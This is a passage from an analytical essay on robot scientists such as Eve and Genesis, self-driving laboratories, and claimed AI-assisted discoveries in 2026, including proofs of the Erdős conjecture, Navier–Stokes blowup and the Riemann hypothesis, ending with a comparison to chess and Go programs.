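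Sparkes and colleagues describe a three-stage alternative. Eve begins with an ordinary screen, but stops once it has enough "hits", or compounds that seem to work. It then retests the hits at several concentrations to remove false positives. Third, it uses machine learning to relate the compounds' chemical structures to their effects and predict which untested compounds are worth trying. Eve tests those, adds the results to its data and predicts again.

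When Eve chooses which compounds to test next, it balances close relatives of its best hits against compounds with unfamiliar structures. Testing only close relatives may miss a better drug with a different structure, but always testing unfamiliar compounds would make no use of earlier results. King and colleagues describe Eve's hypotheses as inductive, because they generalise from tested compounds to untested ones, while Adam's were abductive.

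Eve's best-known results concern malaria. It found that TNP-470, a compound developed to treat cancer, strongly inhibits an enzyme called DHFR from *Plasmodium vivax*, one of the parasites that cause the disease. In 2018 the team reported that triclosan, an antimicrobial ingredient of some toothpastes, inhibits DHFR from both *P. vivax* and the deadlier *P. falciparum*, including drug-resistant forms of the enzyme. Scientists already knew that triclosan could stop the parasites growing, as Discover notes, but had struggled to establish which enzymes it acted on. Here Eve's contribution was to identify a target rather than a new substance. Either compound would need much more testing before doctors could use it to treat malaria.

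King and colleagues report that Eve outperformed standard screening in an economic model. To illustrate how that can happen with invented figures, suppose a collection of 14,400 compounds contains 144 useful ones, and each test costs $1. Testing everything costs $14,400, or $100 per useful compound. If Eve tests 4,800 well-chosen compounds and finds 96 of the useful ones, the cost falls to $50 per useful compound. But Eve misses the other 48, so the saving is worthwhile only if tests are expensive enough or the missed compounds are worth little enough.

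Eve's real collection also had 14,400 compounds, and its robots could test more than 10,000 a day, so a full screen would have taken less than two days. Choosing compounds carefully is more useful with a drug company's collection, which can contain millions.

The economic model compares Eve with standard screening, which is itself largely automated, so it does not show that Eve is cheaper than human scientists. In 2010 Sparkes and colleagues wrote that neither Adam nor Eve was yet cost-effective compared with people, though they expected prices to fall. King has since admitted that hiring a student to do the triclosan work would probably have been cheaper.

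In the 2026 interview that Robohub reprinted, King also said that Eve "optimises a process, rather than doing pure science". Eve looks for compounds that score well against a target, whereas Adam tried to fill a gap in biologists' knowledge.

### Genesis

Genesis, the third robot scientist, is meant to return to explanation on a much larger scale by modelling the whole yeast cell, in which thousands of genes, proteins and small molecules affect one another. A wrong prediction rarely shows which part of the model is at fault, because every prediction depends on many assumptions. King's group therefore expects to need a vast number of experiments, each designed to test the model.

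They have already tried the idea with Eve, studying how yeast switches to consuming alcohol when it runs out of sugar. An automatically developed model of that switch, published in 2019, predicted better than the best earlier version and added 92 genes (a 45% increase) and 1,048 interactions (a 147% increase).

Genesis is designed around 1,000 tiny computer-controlled vessels for growing yeast. Most biology laboratories have fewer than ten comparable vessels. The machine will be able to choose from about 20,000 yeast strains and 10,000 drugs. For each culture, it will measure about 100 small molecules and the activity of about 6,000 genes, whereas Adam measured only growth.

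The target for Genesis has changed. In the abstract of a 2021 talk, *Automating Science using Robot Scientists*, King said that it would run 10,000 cycles of hypothesis and experiment a day. *Genesis* (Tiukova, Brunnsåker and colleagues, 2024) puts the figure at 1,000 and gives 10,000 a day as the planned number of chemical measurements. Even 1,000 cycles a day would be remarkable. The group hopes to show that Genesis gives a hundred times as much value for money as a human scientist in an ordinary laboratory.

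In 2024 only 12 of the 1,000 vessels were working. The group still had to connect them to the measuring instruments and write software to manage so many experiments at once. They had finished other parts, including a program that runs the mass spectrometer, which can analyse a sample in five seconds, and a database that software can search without human help. They had also built a system that uses abduction to suggest improvements to a model of yeast metabolism. It produced 2,094 different hypotheses, so progress was now limited by how many the group could test.

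King's group published new biology in 2026, using Eve rather than the finished machine. *Investigating uncharacterised genes in Saccharomyces cerevisiae using robot scientists* (Bjurström, Gower and colleagues, 2026) examines YGR067C, one of about 880 yeast genes whose function is still unknown. It compares normal yeast with a strain that lacks the gene, and proposes that YGR067C regulates genes involved in respiration and alcohol consumption while sugar is still available.

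*Agentic AI integrated with scientific knowledge* (Brunnsåker, Gower and colleagues, June 2026) describes a more ambitious system that uses Genesis's mass spectrometry software. A logic program looked for patterns in about 60,000 recorded facts about yeast and linked them to measurements of amino acids, producing 1,933 hypotheses. Language models then designed experiments to test some of these hypotheses, and laboratory robots carried out most of the work. A typical hypothesis was that yeast with less of the amino acid arginine resists caffeine better.

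The group reported results for nine hypotheses. One came from the system's analysis of an earlier experiment, and another needed no new experiment because the database already held the answer.

| Effect on the yeast's resistance | Number of hypotheses | Example |
|---|---|---|
| As predicted | 3 | Arginine made caffeine more harmful |
| Opposite to the prediction | 3 | Lysine protected yeast from very sugary conditions |
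| No clear effect | 3 | Arginine did not protect yeast from lithium |

Three of the nine predictions succeeded, which is unimpressive given that each could be right, wrong or show no effect. The amino acid also built up inside the cells as predicted in only one of the three successes, the caffeine case, so the reasoning behind the other two was at least partly wrong. But some of the failed predictions led to new observations, such as the protective effect of lysine. After the first formic acid experiment showed the opposite of the predicted effect, the system searched the data for another substance that might protect yeast from the acid. It suggested aminoadipate, and the next experiment supported its suggestion by showing partial protection.

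People still prepared solutions, occasionally moved plates, carried data between machines that were not on the same network and checked the experiments for safety. Brunnsåker and colleagues say this took no intellectual input beyond setting the system's scope and limits. In April 2026, King said his group was still trying to run larger-scale experiments with Genesis.

### Self-driving laboratories

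Most automated laboratories have followed Eve's example rather than Adam's. A self-driving laboratory uses the results of one set of experiments to choose the next, usually to improve something measurable, such as the yield of a chemical reaction. *Autonomous ‘self-driving’ laboratories*, a 2025 review, finds that optimisation is the most common kind of experiment in these laboratories.

In 2020, researchers at the University of Liverpool reported that their mobile robot had run 688 experiments in eight days and increased the effectiveness of a photocatalyst, a material that uses light to drive a reaction, sixfold. SAMPLE, another self-driving laboratory, designs, makes and tests proteins in repeated cycles. Both systems can make real progress with an optimiser and a reliable way to score each result, without a theory of why one recipe works better than another.

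A claim to have made something new is harder to check than a claim to a better score. A-Lab, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, makes solid materials by mixing and heating powders. In November 2023 its builders reported that it had produced 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days, which they described as new. Software had predicted that the compounds should exist. A-Lab identified its products from the way they scattered X-rays.

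A group that included the chemists Leslie Schoop and Robert Palgrave re-examined the X-ray data and concluded in 2024 that A-Lab had not discovered any new materials. They thought about two thirds of the claimed successes were probably known compounds in which different metals are mixed at random among the same positions. The prediction software had treated each metal as having its own positions, so known compounds looked new. Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab work, accepted that a person could analyse the X-ray data better, but defended the project as a demonstration of what an autonomous laboratory could do.

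A-Lab remains a real achievement in automated chemistry, but the criticism leaves it without good evidence that it made new materials. The weak point was the interpretation of results, where a mistake can lead to a false discovery even if the experiment was run well. Such claims can also persist after being criticised, and *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, from September 2026, still lists A-Lab as having made new compounds.

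### Was the answer already in the machine?

In the 1840s, Ada Lovelace wrote that Charles Babbage's design for a mechanical computer could not originate anything, but could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform." Her objection, applied to Adam, is that its discoveries were implicit in the problem its builders gave it. They supplied the model of yeast, the database of genes and the rule for matching them, so anyone with enough patience could have worked out the same 20 hypotheses.

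King and colleagues admit that this argument "has real teeth", but reply that robot scientists learn from observing the physical world, so their conclusions do not simply follow from what programmers put in. This is a good answer with respect to the results. Adam's builders could have predicted which genes it would test, but not which hypotheses the experiments would support. If the answers had already been in the program, King's group would not have seen six of its nine predictions fail in 2026.

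Something can also be implicit in existing knowledge and still be a discovery. King gives an example from 1986, when Don Swanson noticed that some papers linked fish oil to the thickness of blood, while others linked the thickness of blood to Raynaud's syndrome, a condition that restricts blood flow to the fingers. Swanson connected fish oil with the syndrome, which no paper had done directly.

The objection is stronger when applied to the kinds of ideas a machine can have. Adam could connect any gene in its model to any enzyme, but it could not propose that a gene regulates other enzymes, because its model had no way to express that. More experiments of the same kind would not have helped. King accepts the general point in his 2026 survey, writing that a scientist "can discover only what its language enables it to represent". People face the same limit, but they can invent a new concept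 when the old ones fail. King considers how a machine could do this an unsolved problem.

### Who chose the problem?

Another objection is that robot scientists are tools, because people decide what they work on. Some critics suggested "laboratory assistant" as a better name. Sparkes and colleagues conceded that Adam and Eve were not independent workers, but replied that laboratory assistants do not generally form hypotheses, decide how to test them and interpret the results.

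King and colleagues also appeal to a technical standard that defines an autonomous robot as one that performs "a given task" without human intervention while adapting to conditions. Adam was autonomous by that definition, except when it broke down. But under this definition someone else gives the robot its task, which is what the critics object to. Adam's builders decided that orphan enzymes were worth studying and that growth was what to measure. A robot vacuum cleaner would also be autonomous by this standard, so meeting it doesn't settle whether Adam was a scientist.

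A better defence is that human scientists often work on problems that someone else has chosen. Doctoral students commonly get theirs from a supervisor, and nobody credits the supervisor with the student's discoveries for that reason. The comparison works for the 20 hypotheses, which Adam could reject, but a student can also decide that the question was a bad one, and Adam could not.

In his recent writing, King concedes much of the critics' case. He says that people largely determine the instruments, the permitted actions and the language for stating hypotheses in present systems, and that the systems rarely decide which problems matter. He treats autonomy as separate from merit, so a closely supervised machine could make an important discovery while an independent one produced only trivia.

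Adam also depended on people to get its findings accepted. King and colleagues observe that Adam's work was published mainly because the scientists behind it were already credible in their field. A biologist who doubted a result could question the team, and the team could repeat the experiment by hand, as they did for the lysine enzyme. But Adam recorded its work in far more detail than most human researchers do. Its records cover more than 10,000 units of research and 6.6 million measurements, so a sceptic could trace a conclusion back to the individual wells of yeast.

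## What have language-model systems discovered?

A language model can write anything that people express in words, computer code or formal mathematics, whereas Adam could only form hypotheses in terms that its builders supplied. Much of what a model writes may be wrong, so researchers turn these models into research systems by pairing them with a way to tell good proposals from bad ones.

### From predicting text to doing research

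A research system consists of a language model, a goal and tools such as a search engine, a computer for running programs, or a proof checker. The model proposes an answer or a next step. A tool tests it and returns the result as text, which the model uses in its next proposal. Guo and colleagues describe systems that run the whole closed loop this way, starting with the literature.

People can also run many copies of the model, usually called agents, at once. Suppose each attempt at a problem has an independent one-in-1,000 chance of success. Out of 5,000 attempts, about five should succeed, and the chance that at least one does is over 99% (1 − 0.999^5000). But if the test wrongly accepts 1% of the failures, about 50 wrong answers will pass along with the five right ones, and somebody will have to tell them apart. Running many agents is therefore most useful where the test is reliable.

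The best evidence that AI can make important discoveries comes from mathematics, partly because mathematics needs no laboratory and has the most reliable test of whether a result is correct. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs so precisely that a computer can check every step. If a proof passes, it doesn't matter whether a person or a machine wrote it. Lean's users have also built Mathlib, a shared library of definitions and theorems that new proofs can rely on.

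### The Erdős unit distance conjecture

On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had refuted an 80-year-old conjecture by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, calls it the first somewhat famous problem that a language model had resolved.

The problem concerns points on a flat surface. If you place n points, how many pairs can be exactly one unit apart? Four points at the corners of a unit square give four such pairs, but two equilateral triangles that share a side also use four points and give five. For large n, Erdős knew that a suitably scaled square grid gives slightly more than n pairs, and he conjectured that no arrangement does much better. In mathematical terms, for any ε above 0, however small, the number of pairs should stay below

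n^(1+ε)

once n is large enough. To refute this, it isn't enough to find one surprising arrangement. One has to show that for some fixed ε, there are arrangements with at least that many pairs for larger and larger values of n.

A computer cannot do this by trying arrangements one at a time, because the claim covers infinitely many values of n. Sendhil Mullainathan, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), called the refutation a real conceptual advance, according to *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), an article in China's Science and Technology Daily. He said the AI had introduced some new, small-scale abstractions instead of relying on brute force, but had still combined ideas already in the mathematical literature.

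The result supports the claim that a machine can outdo people at a task set for it, since Erdős posed the question and mathematicians had failed to answer it for eight decades. It is weaker evidence about individual greatness, because mathematicians admire Erdős partly for asking questions like this one.

### Fluids that blow up

The next famous problem to be solved was the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water move. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a smooth flow in three dimensions always stays smooth or can "blow up", with some quantity becoming infinite after a finite time. OpenAI released a proof that blowup can occur in September 2026.

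Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University were working on a rival proof. Early that month they had published blowup results for several related equations, including the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. Their results allowed a smooth outside force to act on the fluid. Tao (2026), a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, called the work "a remarkable achievement". He wrote that the arguments contained significant AI input but that Alpöge and Buckmaster had spent weeks reworking them. He added that outside events had forced them to publish much earlier than planned.

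The basic strategy came from two other mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. It starts with a known solution and repeatedly adds small, rapidly varying corrections. The slowly varying part of the flow amplifies each correction exponentially, until the correction dominates and the next one can begin. AI helped to take this strategy further than Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had.

On 20 November, Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a Navier–Stokes result that needs no outside force, which Williams describes as stronger than OpenAI's. They used a computer to build an approximate solution that keeps repeating its own shape at smaller scales, then proved that an exact solution lies nearby. With Matei Coiculescu, they also published a proof for the Euler equations without an outside force. Both proofs have Lean versions.

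A Lean proof doesn't necessarily confirm the written argument that accompanies it. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, describes a study by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who found that the Lean proof released with OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result does not correspond to the written one. An AI system that translates a proof into Lean may prove the same theorem in a different way. The theorem is then true, but Lean has not checked the written argument.

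### Hundreds of results at once

In October, OpenAI released so many results at once that mathematicians now call the event "The Drop". Williams counts 706 significant results. Torres cites a count of 377 from Quanta Magazine, where Konstantin Kakaes reported that most of them came from a single prompt.

By either count, this is the clearest support so far for the claim that machines could produce more science in total. Someone who writes one prompt per problem contributes little beyond choosing the problem, so the number of results depends mainly on how much computing a company will pay for. But counting results gives a minor lemma the same weight as a major theorem, and counting new drugs has the same flaw.

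Checking also takes time. On 12 November Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, pointed out that nobody had yet run the strictest Lean tests on many of the October results. Neal McBurnett, a writer who follows the subject closely, downloaded all the Lean proofs OpenAI had supplied and checked that they were internally consistent. He writes in *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) that he did not understand any of them. His checks are still useful, because a reader can confirm a formal proof without understanding it, but they don't show mathematicians which results are worth learning from.

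### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis was the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics. Bernhard Riemann posed it in 1859, and it remained open for 167 years. It concerns the zeta function, which for suitable values of s is the infinite sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

Mathematicians can extend this function to nearly all complex numbers, which have a real part and an imaginary part. The extended function equals zero at certain points. Some of these, the negative even numbers, are easy to find. The hypothesis is that all the others have a real part of 1/2, so they lie on a single "critical line".

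The positions of these zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. A standard formula estimates 78,628 primes below one million, which is 130 more than the true number, 78,498. If the hypothesis holds, the error at one million cannot exceed about 550, and a similar limit applies to every larger number. Mathematicians had already proved hundreds of results that begin "If the Riemann hypothesis is true" (Yates, 2026, *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*), and a proof of the hypothesis confirms all their conclusions.

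#### A partial result in August

Anthropic announced its first result in this area in August 2026. An internal version of its model Claude, asked to resolve the Riemann hypothesis, had failed but had proved a weaker result, that more than two thirds of the nontrivial zeros of the Riemann zeta function lie on the critical line. In 2020 the best proven share was about five twelfths. Lamzouri explained the result to other mathematicians in *More than two thirds of the zeros of the Riemann zeta function*, a talk at the Max Planck Institute for Mathematics in Bonn.

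According to Anthropic, Claude offered to write up the result as a paper and recommended that a human number theorist check it. Alpöge and his colleague Ralph Furman examined the work and its relation to earlier research, while Claude and another employee, Eric Easley, produced a Lean version. Raising the share of zeros does not necessarily bring a full proof closer, since even 99% would leave infinitely many zeros unaccounted for. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* described the hypothesis as "no closer to being solved than it was a week ago". Three months later, Alpöge and Claude had a full proof.

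#### How Alpöge and Claude found the proof

*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's account of the work and summarises his timeline, from 6 October to 16 November. Alpöge had hoped since his student days to work on the problem, and had tried to learn every tool that might help. The timeline begins with a result that OpenAI had announced, in which he recognised a form of an older argument by the Russian mathematician Sergei Stepanov.

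Stepanov had found a simple way to prove a version of the Riemann hypothesis for certain number systems that behave like polynomials. The problem there comes down to counting points. Stepanov built a polynomial that equals zero at every point he wanted to count, and does so several times over, as (x − 3)² does twice at x = 3. A polynomial of degree d has at most d zeros, counting repeats. If it has at least m repeats at each of N points, then

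N ≤ d / m

A polynomial of degree 1,000 with ten repeats at each point therefore allows at most 100 points. Stepanov could tighten his limit by arranging more repeats without raising the degree too far.

Differentiating a polynomial makes its repeated zeros easy to detect, but nobody knows how to differentiate a whole number, so the method did not carry over to the ordinary primes. Alpöge saw how two ideas worked together in a simpler setting and steered Claude towards a similar situation in the real problem. They then looked at theta lifts, which turn one highly symmetric function into another, as a substitute for repeated zeros. For numbers up to X, Claude suggested a chain of about √X lifts, each standing in for one repeat. For numbers up to a million, the chain would have about 1,000 lifts.

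Alpöge presents this as one of dozens of contributions from Claude that astonished him, and writes that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". He admits he has little mastery of some of the mathematics in the later stages, so his description of those parts relies on Claude's summaries. His account is the main evidence about who did what. As an Anthropic employee, he has an interest in making Claude look good, but it is unusual for a mathematician to give away so much of the credit for such a prestigious proof.

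#### How other people checked it

Alpöge released the proof on 20 November as 17 million lines of Lean, without a conventional paper. Williams thinks this is probably more Lean code than people have ever written. Andrew Sutherland of MIT and then Simon DeDeo of Carnegie Mellon University compiled it independently. A day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct, using four tests that Buzzard had set out the week before.

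1. The formal statement must match the hypothesis that mathematicians have in mind. Mathlib already contained a statement of it, which experts in Lean and number theory had examined carefully.
2. The code must compile. Dozens of people compiled it without errors and obtained the same exported proof.
3. The code must prove that statement and not an easier one that looks the same. Volunteers put Mathlib's statement in a separate file, and two independent programs confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it.
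4. The proof must be valid. Lean's own checker accepted it, as did several others that different people had written in different programming languages. Two of the checkers come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false one, as long as ordinary set theory is sound.

The volunteers ran the last checks on an exported copy of the proof that contained no working code, so nothing hidden in the original files could interfere with the checks. It would take several unrelated errors to let a false proof through, which makes this result more secure than most theorems that human referees have checked.

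The certificate covers only the original hypothesis. Alpöge also announced a proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which makes the same claim about a large family of related functions. As of 26 November, the Lean groups had not certified the generalised proof, according to Naru News' *What is the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

#### A proof that nobody understands

Mathematicians know that the Riemann hypothesis is true, but not yet why. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) ranked the three results that Alpöge announced the same day by how well people had "digested" them. The Euler proof came first, because people can read it. The Navier–Stokes paper came second; it has a clear strategy but still needs to be written up properly. The Riemann proof came last, and seemed to use the full power of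 arithmetic geometry and the Langlands program, two large areas of modern mathematics.

Alpöge first said the written version ran to more than 250,000 pages, but later called that figure a joke, reached by deliberately padding the text. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, puts the real length at about 60,000 pages. Alpöge expects much shorter arguments to follow soon and most of the present one to turn out to be unnecessary.

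De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that the recent AI results aren't proofs, because a proof must be something people can share, follow and learn from. They are right that mathematicians want more than to know whether a statement is true. Tao said in March that people value problems like this one partly because solving them should require new mathematics or a new connection between distant fields. If nobody ever extracts the new ideas from the 17 million lines, mathematicians will have gained much less than they expected.

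But their definition makes it hard to describe what has happened. Before November, mathematicians who relied on the hypothesis were taking a risk, and now they aren't. It is useful to have a word for what removed that risk, and the usual word is "proof". Under their definition, an unchanged text would also become a proof on the day somebody understood it. It seems clearer to say that Alpöge and Claude have proved the hypothesis and that mathematicians don't yet understand the proof.

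A human attempt at the proof offers a rough comparison. On the day Alpöge announced the AI-assisted proof, Ravi Vakil of Stanford University posted a 940-page draft proof of the generalised hypothesis by Alessandro Maria Masullo, who had written it without AI. About eight hours later, Vakil reported that several readers had used AI models to help find problems in it. Masullo had not planned to publish for another year, so it would be unfair to treat the draft as his best effort.

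Yates thinks people will remember this as the moment when AI overtook humans in "arguably the most difficult of human mental endeavours". The proof is the best evidence so far for the most demanding meaning of "surpass", matching the greatest individuals, because many of the greatest mathematicians had tried the problem and failed. It falls short of that standard because a person guided the work and because it answered Riemann's question rather than founding a discipline. Mathematicians can't judge whether the proof contains new concepts on the scale of Riemann's own until they have understood it.

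### Software and papers

Outside mathematics, no program can certify that a discovery is real, so each system needs another way to judge its work. *The AI scientist arrives* (Ying, 2026) discusses two such systems whose results appeared in *Nature* in 2026.

Google's Empirical Research Assistant writes scientific software. A researcher supplies a task with a measurable goal, such as forecasting next week's hospital admissions. A language model writes a program, the system runs and scores it, and the model then rewrites it. The system keeps a tree of versions and mostly extends the promising branches, but occasionally returns to neglected ones.

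In the 2025 preprint, Google's researchers reported 40 new methods for combining data from single cells that beat the best human-made methods on a public leaderboard. They also reported 14 models that forecast COVID-19 hospital admissions better than the combined forecast of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, in tests on past data. These are strong results on set tasks in several fields. But people had already turned each problem into a number to maximise, which can be much of the work in science. A program can also score well for reasons that will not hold outside the test, so it is better to test forecasting models on future data than on past data.

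The AI Scientist, a system from the Tokyo company Sakana AI, attempts whole research projects in machine learning. It proposes an idea, writes the code, runs the experiments, draws the graphs and writes the paper. Machine learning suits it because the experiments run entirely on a computer. In 2025 its developers chose three of the system's papers and, with the organisers' agreement, submitted them to a workshop at a leading conference. Reviewers knew that some submissions might come from AI, but not which ones. One of the three papers received scores of 6, 7 and 6 out of 10, enough for acceptance, and the developers withdrew it as planned.

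This showed that a machine could produce a passable paper from start to finish, but the standard was modest. The workshop accepted most of its submissions, while the main conference rejected most. The accepted paper reported that an idea had not worked, and it credited a well-known type of neural network to the wrong author. One acceptance from three hand-picked papers is also weak evidence of the quality of everything else the system wrote, and it does not show that a machine does research better than a typical scientist.

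Ying says such systems still invent facts, produce results that nobody can reproduce, and make "silent errors", which give a plausible answer with no sign that something went wrong. Silent errors are the most worrying for a system that works alone. If a program crashes, the model can read the error message and try again, but if the program analyses the wrong column of data without raising an error, the system will continue from a false result.

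### A search by 950 agents

Anthropic announced on 23 September 2026 that it had opened a molecular biology laboratory earlier in the year. Claude agents read the literature there and form hypotheses, and human scientists test them by experiment. It also announced the laboratory's first discovery, which MIT Technology Review's *AIを「発見の主体」に据えるAI企業、科学の営みとのずれ* examined a week later. The article is the Japanese edition of one called *When can we say AI made a scientific discovery?*

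Biologists have collected millions of DNA sequences, far more than they have studied closely. Anthropic set 950 agents to search such a collection. Within 21 hours, they found a repeating pattern in the DNA around a known enzyme. Anthropic said that nobody had described this pattern before, and compared it with the one that led to the gene-editing tool CRISPR.

The comparison annoyed some biologists. One wrote in a widely shared post that finding a cluster of odd genes and repeats is often the easy part, and the head of the drug company Eli Lilly endorsed the post. Critics also pointed to earlier research on the subject and accused Anthropic of exaggerating.

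The history of CRISPR supports them. Japanese researchers noticed its repeats in bacterial DNA in 1987. Biologists took about twenty years to establish that the repeats belong to an immune system that protects bacteria from viruses, and Doudna and Charpentier's team turned that system into a gene-editing tool only in 2012. CRISPR became important because scientists learned what the pattern did and how to use it. Anthropic's agents had got only as far as the Japanese researchers did in 1987, and most odd patterns in DNA never lead to anything comparable.

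The search itself may still be valuable, as MIT Technology Review acknowledges. The 950 agents worked 21 hours each, a total of 19,950 hours, which is about what one person works in ten years at 2,000 hours a year. An hour of an agent's time isn't equivalent to an hour of a biologist's, but no laboratory could put 950 biologists on such a search at short notice. The finding therefore gives some support to the idea that machines will outproduce people through sheer numbers, but it isn't evidence that they understand biology better.

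### Comparisons with human researchers

None of these discoveries came from a contest in which people and machines worked on the same problem under the same conditions. Such contests are rare because good researchers' time is expensive and research results are hard to grade.

Chenglei Si and colleagues at Stanford University asked experts to judge proposals for research on language models without knowing who had written them. The experts rated the AI's proposals as more novel than those of human researchers. In 2025 the Stanford group tested the ideas in practice by recruiting 43 researchers and randomly assigning each of them a human or an AI idea to carry out. Each project took over 100 hours. Other experts then reviewed the resulting papers without knowing where the ideas had come from.

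Scores for the AI's ideas fell much further than scores for the human ideas, which ended up ahead on several measures. Ideas were assigned at random, so the better researchers couldn't pick the better ideas. The model dates from 2024, so the result is weak evidence about whether today's models have better ideas than people. But it shows that experts can badly misjudge an AI's idea from its proposal, which is a reason to give less weight to studies that evaluate only proposals.

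Ying reports that MIRA, a system described in a third Nature paper of 2026, diagnosed patients more accurately than physicians did. Diagnosis, like research, involves choosing tests and weighing rival explanations. But a doctor is usually trying to identify a disease that medicine already recognises, while a researcher may have to discover that the disease exists. The result therefore supports the claim that machines can beat experts at a set task, but does not show how they compare at research.

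### Who made the discovery?

AI companies increasingly present their systems as discoverers. According to MIT Technology Review, some people think this misrepresents science, in which new knowledge comes from many people working together with a growing collection of tools. They see Claude as one of those tools, like the microscope, which nobody credits with discovering bacteria.

The comparison with a microscope fits some cases better than others. A microscope shows its user something, and the user has the idea. Google's software and Anthropic's 950 agents were at least partly like that, because people had defined what would count as success and had to work out what the results meant. But the system that suggested how to replace repeated zeros in a proof about prime numbers supplied a step that the experts were missing, and a human colleague who did that would be credited as an author.

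It seems that neither Alpöge nor Claude would have proved the hypothesis that autumn without the other. Alpöge would have had to master several difficult areas of mathematics before he could even attempt the later stages alone. Claude might not have succeeded alone either, since the internal version that worked on the hypothesis in August did not prove it. This isn't a clean test, because the model may have improved by November and Alpöge had also learned from OpenAI's October results. Both also depended on Stepanov, many other number theorists, and whoever was behind the OpenAI result.

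OpenAI's October results are a stronger case for crediting the system. If a person types one prompt and a model returns a proof, the person has done little more than choose the problem. The early fluid results are a much weaker case, because two mathematicians devised the strategy, and two others developed it with AI and then spent weeks making the arguments readable.

Credit also brings responsibility. Tao was glad that the Riemann proof at least has a human author whom other mathematicians can question. Claude can also answer questions about the proof, some of them better than Alpöge can, but it has no career to lose if its answers are wrong. In a lecture that McBurnett quotes, Tao argued that mathematicians should care less about who proves a theorem first and more about who explains it well. If they follow his advice, much of the credit for the Riemann hypothesis may eventually go to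 people who explain the proof but had no part in finding it.

The division of credit affects how each result bears on King's forecast. If the Riemann proof needed both Alpöge and Claude, it shows that a mathematician with AI can now do what no mathematician managed alone, which King already believed. The theorems that came from single prompts are less famous but better evidence that a machine can surpass people without human help.

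## Does the comparison with chess hold?

AI's most impressive discoveries so far are in mathematics, but King's forecast covers all of science. He expects machines to master the rest of science largely because programs went from novice to world champion in chess and Go.

### How programs passed the champions

Chess players measure ability with Elo ratings. The gap between two ratings predicts the stronger player's average score, counting a win as 1 and a draw as ½:

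expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Here d is the player's lead in rating points. A lead of 100 points predicts a score of 64%, and a lead of 400 predicts 91%.

| Year | Milestone | Program's rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1978 | Chess 4.7 lost to David Levy, an international master who had bet in 1968 that no computer would beat him within ten years | – |
| 1981 | Cray Blitz became the first program to beat a master in a tournament | 2258 |
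| 1988 | HiTech beat an international master rated 2485 | – |
| 1997 | Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, 3½–2½ | – |
| 2014 | Komodo beat Stockfish in the final of a championship for programs | 3210 |
| 2016 | AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, 4–1 | – |
| 2017 | AlphaZero, given only the rules, reached superhuman strength in chess and Go within 24 hours | – |

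The details for 1978 to 1988 come from *human computer chess matches* (2018), a short online history, and the 2014 rating comes from Chess Daily News' *Komodo is the new TCEC Grand Champion*. Magnus Carlsen's 2882 is the highest rating any person has reached, so the formula predicts Komodo would have scored about 87% against him at his best. This is only a rough guide, because programs mostly earn their ratings against each other rather than against people. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* dates superhuman chess to Deep Blue's victory.

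King is right on one important point. Chess programs reached the level of the best human player and kept improving, so that level was not a natural stopping point.

Go supports the comparison less well. Deep Blue searched through huge numbers of possible moves and scored the resulting positions. That method worked badly in Go, where each turn offers far more moves and positions are much harder to score. Skill among Go players also runs continuously from beginner to champion, yet programs stayed at amateur level for years, until researchers combined search with neural networks. AlphaGo's win came 19 years after Deep Blue's. Deep Blue's method never produced a champion Go program, though King could fairly reply that a better method did.

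### One scale or several?

Chess ability has many parts too. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (Ciancarini and Pareschi, 2026), a review of chess research, divides strategic reasoning into nine stages, including calculating ahead, making long-term plans and explaining a move. An engine that calculates far better than people may be unable to explain its moves. It still wins, because only the result counts and deep calculation can make up for poor planning. One number can describe a chess player's strength because every game combines these abilities into a win, a draw or a loss.

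Scientists don't play matches against one another, so nobody can calculate chess-style ratings for them. Explanation also matters more in science than in chess. King and Zenil complain that AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, produced impressive predictions but little understanding of how proteins fold.

Strength in one part of research may not make up for weakness in another. Suppose a project succeeds only if the question, the hypothesis, the experiment and the interpretation are all good. A person who gets each right 70% of the time succeeds in 24% of projects (0.7^4). A machine that gets the last three right 99% of the time, but the question only 10% of the time, succeeds in about 10%. If the person chooses the question and the machine does the rest, they succeed in 68%.

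These invented figures also show how King could be right even if machines don't match people at everything. The machine would overtake the person working alone once it chose good questions 25% of the time, although the person does so 70% of the time.

### Why games suit machines

AlphaZero's training shows why games suited AI so well. According to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Age of the Centaur is Over* (2017), it was given only the rules and began with random play. It played games against itself, adjusted its neural network to favour stronger moves and predict the winner better, then played again with the improved network. This method works only if a computer can simulate the rules exactly, recognise a win, and play as many practice games as it needs.

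| | Chess | Mathematics | Biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | Fixed and known | Fixed axioms, but people can add definitions | Mostly unknown |
| Sign of success | Checkmate | A proof checker accepts the proof | Further experiments agree |
| Typical wait for a result | Seconds or minutes | Seconds to hours | Days or longer |
| Practice on a computer alone | Unlimited | Nearly unlimited | Only as good as the simulation |

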